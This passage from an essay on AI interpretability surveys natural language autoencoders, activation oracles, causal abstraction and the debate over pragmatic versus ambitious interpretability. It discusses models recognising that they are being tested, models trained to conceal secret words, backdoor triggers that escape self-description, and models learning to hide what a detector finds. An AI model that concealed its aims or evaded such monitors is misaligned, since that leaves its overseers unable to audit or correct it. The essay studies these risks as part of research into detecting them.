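Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and confirm anything important with a different method, rather than treat the score as proof that the descriptions are accurate. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the message contained any plausible cue, such as the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

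Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where people need it most, because there is often no independent record to check against when a model may be hiding an aim. Their example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts had an NLA description that mentioned testing, and in seven of these tests the model itself never mentioned it. The percentage of such transcripts fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld take this to show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state might represent the belief "I am being tested", or only that the prompt looks artificial.

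They propose that an NLA's output should separate the part that identifies a state from any claim about the state's role, and mark untested role claims as hypotheses. Researchers could test such a claim by editing it, as with the rabbit. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim implies. They also propose publishing the rate of false claims about inputs, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

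The editing test takes little effort, but a failure would be hard to interpret. The rabbit edit worked only half the time, even though other methods had already found this kind of planning in an earlier Claude model. A true claim could easily fail the test because the model also stores the same information at other layers or positions.

### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reconstructor making a single guess. If an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, the description "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the description.

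Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the text. If the noisy copy could mean either "right" or "up", the text "it is horizontal" identifies it as "right". Training rewards the verbalizer for any text that makes the noise easier to remove. In the table, accuracy is how often another language model could answer questions about the input from the description alone.

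| Model | False or unsupported claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions also contained fewer writing faults, but for two of the three models they were slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most of its claims still lack support in the input, and its reward doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

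After ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that directly rewarded accurate claims, using a language model to check the descriptions against the text. This substantially improved accuracy and did little harm on their other tests, except that the NLA became less likely to report a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For one text, the standard NLA named two universities, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting". A verbalizer can make its descriptions more accurate by leaving out invented details, but if it leaves out too much, the descriptions are no longer useful. The reward also applies only to claims that can be checked against the text, so it doesn't directly improve claims about what the model is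 doing.

In another version of the NLA, the verbalizer reads 28 layers at once, along with a summary of the activations at earlier positions. The extra layers made the NLA better at finding secret words in some models trained to conceal them, because the words were easier to find in earlier layers than in the one the standard NLA reads.

The most important finding is that a rising FVE doesn't guarantee a more useful description. Results on every test improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen3-8B had solved a mathematics problem without writing out its steps, and when a passage of old prose had been written. This is probably because the text has limited space, and details that help to rebuild the activation displace those that an investigator would want. Results on other tests,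 including whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, stopped improving early, possibly because the activations don't contain the information. Detection of secret words kept improving for most of the training, so no single stopping point suits every purpose.

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of the NLA. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training that must recover chosen facts from the activations. This forces the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the synthetic scenes, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

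On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, RECAP raised log-loss by about 0.014 bits. New verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from close to zero without RECAP. Checking the descriptions against a separate linear probe worked better. The probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without RECAP. When an adversary edited the false claims to get a good reconstruction score, the probe was still right 95% of the time, while the probe for the model without RECAP fell to chance.

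This method does check individual claims, but someone has to decide in advance which facts to make readable, and those are unlikely to include a hidden aim. It also can't explain an existing model, because it requires more training, which changes the model's weights.

### Information the model cannot put into words

Better rewards may not be enough if the verbalizer can't describe some of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a speculative concern, using the example of a model with a backdoor. The model responds to the trigger, and researchers may be able to detect the trigger by examining the activations directly, but the model might be unable to describe it. An NLA built from copies of that model could have the same limitation.

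Someone who had found the trigger by other means could still write it down in English. The limit is on what this model can put into words, much as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance. It is also unclear how this limit relates to the word directions that Gurnee and colleagues found, which hold at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. NLAs recover far more variance than that, so they must convey something about the rest, perhaps only by quoting the text that produced the activations.

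The FVE doesn't measure how much information a description leaves out. The missing 20% to 40% could be information that the verbalizer can't express, that didn't fit into 500 tokens, or that it would learn to express with more training. Information about a trigger might account for so little of the variance that describing it would barely change the score. So if a description doesn't mention a trigger, a reader can't tell whether the model has none or has one that the verbalizer can't express.

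Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this hasn't seemed to hold back their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that relied on NLAs would miss whatever the NLAs failed to express. The researchers see methods that work directly on the activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, as a possible safeguard, since these don't depend on the model's ability to describe itself. NLAs may also pick up information that those methods miss because the model doesn't store it along a single direction. But NLAs can't yet describe how a model combines its representations across layers or what algorithm it follows. Researchers were able to state the algorithm for the network that adds numbers on a circle.

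## Whether an explanation need only answer the questions asked

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation before anyone has asked a question about it. Most people who want an explanation already have a question, and the answer can be much shorter than a description of the whole network. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which asks why one thing happened rather than some alternative. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. A good answer to one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others.

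### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a bank's network gives each loan applicant a score, with income and debt in thousands:

score = income − debt/2 − 5 × number of late payments

It approves anyone who scores at least 20.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 2 | 15 | Refused |
| Ben | 40 | 30 | 0 | 25 | Approved |
| Ana last year | 60 | 30 | 2 | 35 | Approved |

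Ana may ask why the network refused her when it approved Ben. The correct answer is that she has two late payments and he has none. If she asks why it refused her this year when it approved her last year, the correct answer is that her income fell. The late payments are irrelevant to this second question because she had the same number last year. Both answers are true but incomplete explanations of the same refusal. Anyone who has the formula, which is a complete explanation, can work out both.

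Van Fraassen says the asker also decides what kind of reason is relevant. Ana wants to know which facts about her made the difference. An engineer might want to know why the network penalises late payments at all, and the answer could be that the bank's staff used to refuse applicants with late payments and the network learned from their decisions.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen sets no limit on what can count as relevant. Someone who considers the positions of the planets relevant could then accept a horoscope as an explanation of almost anything. For a network, we can set the limit by experiment. Ana's score stays at 15 if we change her date of birth, but rises to 25, the same as Ben's, if we remove her late payments. Ana chooses the question, but her choice doesn't determine which answers to it are correct. This is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's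 view that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined.

However, the reply can still leave more than one answer. If Ana just asks why the network refused her, the bank could say that she needed 5,000 more in income, 10,000 less in debt, or one fewer late payment. Any one of these changes would bring her score to exactly 20. If the bank mentions only the debt, it tells the truth, but Ana may wrongly conclude that nothing else would have helped.

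### How long an answer has to be

Suppose that people agree on a list of questions about a network before anyone explains it. An explanation is *sufficient* for the list if a reader can work out every answer from it. Two networks that give the same answers can share an explanation, and two that differ in any answer need different ones. If N patterns of answers are possible, then

length needed = log₂ N bits, rounded up

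Ten yes-or-no questions have at most 2^10, or 1,024, patterns of answers, so an explanation that only has to answer those questions needs at most 10 bits, however many weights the network has. If every pattern occurs in at least one of the networks being explained, no shorter length is enough for all of them.

Answering related questions takes even less information. Suppose the questions are whether the bank's network would approve Ana at an income of 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000. A higher income never lowers the score, so once the answers change from no to yes they stay at yes. Only 11 patterns of answers are possible, so 4 bits are enough to specify one. In words, the explanation is "It approves her from 50,000 upwards." A list of ten noes and yeses would also be sufficient, but the sentence is a better explanation because it shows how the answers are related and also covers incomes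 that weren't asked about, such as 75,000.

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only what matters, which can make an explanation much shorter. A complete explanation of the network that memorised a million telephone numbers needs about 23 million bits, while the answer to "Does any of the numbers begin with 9?" needs one. But if the list includes a question about each person's number, the explanation again needs about 23 million bits. A complete explanation of a network's behaviour is one that suffices to answer a list with one question for every input.

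A short answer can be very hard to establish. "The network never outputs X" is one bit of information, but a network that reads 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible inputs, too many to test one by one. Sometimes an insight makes the search unnecessary, as it did for the claim that f never exceeds 2. There may not always be such an insight, because ReLU neurons can do logic. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if both a and b are 1, and 1 − a turns yes into no. Enough of these parts can form a network that checks a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and outputs 1 if the solution works. Showing that this network never outputs 1 requires showing that the puzzle has no solution. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

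The two possible answers also differ in how easily a reader can check them. A single input that makes the network output X proves that it sometimes does, but there may be no short proof that it never does, in which case the reader has to trust whoever gave the answer.

### Questions about changes inside a network

Some questions are about what a network would do if part of its computation were different. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a theory called *causal abstraction* to determine when researchers can use a simple model to answer such questions correctly. A researcher maps each variable in the simple model to a group of neurons, changes a variable in the simple model, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the outputs. If the outputs agree for every change in a chosen set, the simple model is exact relative to that set.

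The 1,000-neuron network h is a small example. The simple model outputs A − B, where A is twice how far x is past 0.5 and B is twice how far x is past 1.5. We map A to the first 500 neurons and B to the rest.

1. Run h on x = 2 and record the values of the first 500 neurons, which add up to 3.
2. Run h on x = 0.75, where the two groups normally add up to 0.5 and 0, but put the recorded values in place of the first group's.
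3. The simple model predicts 3 − 0, and h does output 3.

No ordinary input makes h output more than 2, so we could not have predicted this from a description of its graph. The simple model is exact for changes of this kind, although it doesn't represent any individual neuron. It can't predict what happens if we replace only 50 of the 500 values, because that depends on weights it leaves out.

The method's weakness is that the researcher also chooses the mapping. A network might store x, y and z in three neurons and then add all three in one step. A researcher could claim that it first computes the subtotal x + y, and map this subtotal to the x and y neurons together. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. If we copy in the values of the x and y neurons from a run on 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 12, as the claim predicts, because the subtotal is now 9 and z is still 3. But the claims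 that it first computes y + z or x + z pass the same kind of test, even though the network computes none of these subtotals.

More flexible mappings make this worse. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one of their experiments, an account of how language models solve a grammatical task got a perfect score on models with random weights that couldn't do the task. A powerful enough mapping carries out the algorithm itself, so it seems fair to treat the mapping as part of the explanation and include it when judging how simple the explanation is.

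### Predicting a model from what it says about itself

Language models can answer questions about their own behaviour, and people can check whether those answers help them predict what the model will do. In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested this property, which they called *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was misleading about the model, even though the answer about eagles was right.

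Chen and colleagues found that explanations given by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led people to wrong predictions of this kind, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions. In 2025 Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test to longer answers. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but helped much less with predicting its medical suggestions.

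These explanations come from the model whose behaviour is in doubt, and that model may leave out what it relied on. Another approach is to ask a second model that can read the first model's activations.

### Asking a second model about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They write a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" and put a placeholder in front of it for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

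h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and 64,000 are questions about instructions the model was given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this kind of training works only where researchers can find out the true answer. An oracle that answers a question about a hidden aim has to generalise from easier questions.

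Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with secrets, such as models that give hints about a word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It identified a concealed instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers wrote two versions of each question, chose the better one using separate prompts, and reported its results. They also warn that the oracle often answers with little basis, because its training doesn't teach it to express doubt.

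In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name and asked for the facts about that person. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The trained models answered more than 80% of direct questions correctly, but on yes-or-no questions about the same facts they were right only about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. If a model's own answers depend this much on the form of the question, it is hard to say what the oracle should have found in its activations.

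The oracle's answers also depend on wording. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that recommended walking in 16 cases. The activations came from a passage that included the model's stated choice, so the question should have been easy.

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
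| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

The activations were the same each time. The last question also gives the two possible answers, and choosing between them by coin toss would get 11 or more right about one time in ten. So it isn't clear that the better wording helped the oracle read the activations.

The choice of layer can matter even more. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle for one model found secret words 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through the model, and 41% when given them from three quarters of the way through. There were 20 possible words, so always guessing the same one would have been right 5% of the time. An auditor who used only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret.

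### Whether oracles read the activations

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on models not trained to keep secrets. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. For instance, the oracle might describe a model working on a mathematics problem as "uncertain about its calculations", which is nearly always true. More specific answers were often wrong. The oracle described a problem about arranging plates as one about the letters in "BANANA", and a problem about melting ice cubes as one about hens' eggs.

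Even a correct answer doesn't show that the oracle found it in the model's reasoning. The oracle is well practiced at reconstructing nearby words, so it may answer by reconstructing the text and reading that. To test this, Jakkli and colleagues had the model produce exactly the same words while working on two versions of a puzzle, a complete one that gave the length and width of a swimming pool and an incomplete one that gave only its area. They then gave the oracle the activations from those words. Although the model's earlier text and state differed between the versions, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never named the missing information.

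In one experiment, the oracle's answers did reflect something that the text didn't show. The researchers pushed the model towards talking like a pirate, but too slightly for another language model to detect any change in its writing. The oracle's answers still mentioned adventure and the sea. Training a model to keep a secret may shift its activations in a similarly uniform way, which could explain why oracles did better in the original tests.

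Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training by writing new questions that the preceding text would not answer but the activations might, and by giving the oracle five layers at once. On their set of tests, where guessing scores 0, the average rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also filtered out invented answers by having the oracle answer ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight agreed. When the oracle had to name a secret word, this raised accuracy from 46.6% for a single answer to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. The filtered oracle is still useful to someone looking for leads, but not to someone who needs an answer about a particular case.

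Bauer and colleagues think earlier tests made oracles look worse than they are. On one test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always said "No". But when a sycophantic case was paired at random with an ordinary one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of measure and found at most 60%, so the default to "No" can't fully explain the poor results. The two groups used different models and examples.

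Oracles can also miss behaviour that predates them. Researchers usually train an oracle on an ordinary model and then use it on a version with an added quirk. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* instead trained the oracle from a model that already had the quirk, and the oracle rarely identified the quirk. Some unwanted behaviours emerge during a model's first training, so there may be no ordinary version to train the oracle on.

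### Questions nobody has asked yet

The savings described so far depend on knowing the question before writing the explanation, and they mostly disappear otherwise. Suppose a network stores m unrelated yes-or-no facts, and a reader will later want to know one of them, but the writer can't tell which. A standard result in information theory is that the explanation needs at least 0.53 × m bits even if the reader accepts a wrong answer one time in ten, which is more than half the length of a complete list.

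Instead of writing everything down in advance, investigators can keep the network and examine it when a question comes up. Oracles and experiments both work this way, but somebody still has to think of the question. Natural language autoencoders have an advantage here because their descriptions can include something the investigator hadn't considered, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test.

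Safety questions often concern every possible input. Knowing why a model refused one harmful request is not enough to rule out that another wording would succeed. An explanation that is right on average may miss this wording, so its error has to be small on every input.

A commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that no person can hold all the detail in a large model, so perhaps the goal should be that a person can answer any specific question, given enough time. But to answer perfectly, the person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would make the answer wrong, which again requires knowing all the detail.

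This is right for some networks but too strong as a general rule. We have to consider both neurons to show that f never exceeds 2, but we don't need to know how steeply the output rises before it levels off. If someone added a thousand neurons that could together change the output by at most 0.01, we could say that it never exceeds 2.01 without describing any of them. To answer a question about all inputs, an explanation must account for every part of the network, but for many parts it may be enough to show that they can't change the answer, which is much less than a complete description. But as Gross and colleagues found with the network that picks the largest of four numbers, limits on small errors can be very hard to prove even when they are true. For large language models, nobody has limits of this kind that are tight enough to settle most safety questions.

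Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether a network might have a good explanation for each small region of its inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. Regional explanations would be enough if together they covered every input and were few enough to read. The three-part description of f is an example. But if a network needs a million regions, the result will be closer to a table than an explanation.

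### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is worth pursuing. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that it isn't in their AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's behaviour to a paragraph, since its weights fill terabytes. If someone could, they say, the model was probably far larger than it needed to be. They also argue that any large compression loses the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

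Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of molecules. They recommend looking for broad patterns of activity that represent something like honesty, and strengthening or weakening these patterns directly.

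Their argument about size is persuasive against explaining a large language model completely, but it doesn't apply to answering one question. A paragraph can explain why a model closes a string with a double quotation mark without making the rest of the model unnecessary. Their point about unusual cases is more serious, but it also counts against their own proposal. A pattern that represents honesty in most conversations may not do so in the rare one that matters, and someone has to check. They also describe the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent, which seems too harsh. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several engineering improvements from it, including better vision models after researchers discovered what some of the models' tokens were doing.

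Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds on a circle, has also moved away from full reverse-engineering. His team at Google DeepMind announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which resemble the real problem and can be tested on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could detect when it was being tested, where simple steering of the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

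Under this programme, an explanation only needs to answer the questions asked, and researchers can test whether the answer was useful. But the programme depends on choosing good proxy tasks, because if no one thinks of a task that would reveal a particular danger, good results on other tasks provide little evidence about it.

In defending the ambitious aim, Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and may suggest a wrong explanation, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were false. He also expects future systems to be very different from current ones, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

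He admits that full understanding may be impossible and that nobody has an exact definition of it. But he argues researchers can still measure progress towards it, for example by replacing a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and checking how much performance suffers. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. One sign of progress is that the circuits they find are getting smaller. In 2022, the explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. In his team's sparse models, which are built to be readable, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. He partly concedes that this difference in models makes the comparison favour the newer result. His next goal is a readable version of GPT-1,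 a 2018 language model.

The commenter who thought full understanding unattainable still wanted people to work on most of the projects Gao describes, because they may produce new tools, but objected to justifying the work by an impossible goal. Others worried more about the pragmatic approach, because a model trained to remove whatever a detector finds may learn to hide it from the detector. They hoped that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a large model.

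*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Nanda's team, argues that the pragmatic programme will gradually stop producing understanding. Examining a model's internals takes more effort than only asking it questions, and the programme judges both methods by the same results. Researchers will therefore keep whichever method scores best, whether or not it explains anything. The essay says they should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure. It adds that natural language autoencoders do neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a statement, and the statement may be invented.

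The warning about incentives is reasonable, but the verdict on autoencoders is too harsh, because unreliable descriptions still led Anthropic's researchers to the training data behind the Russian answers.
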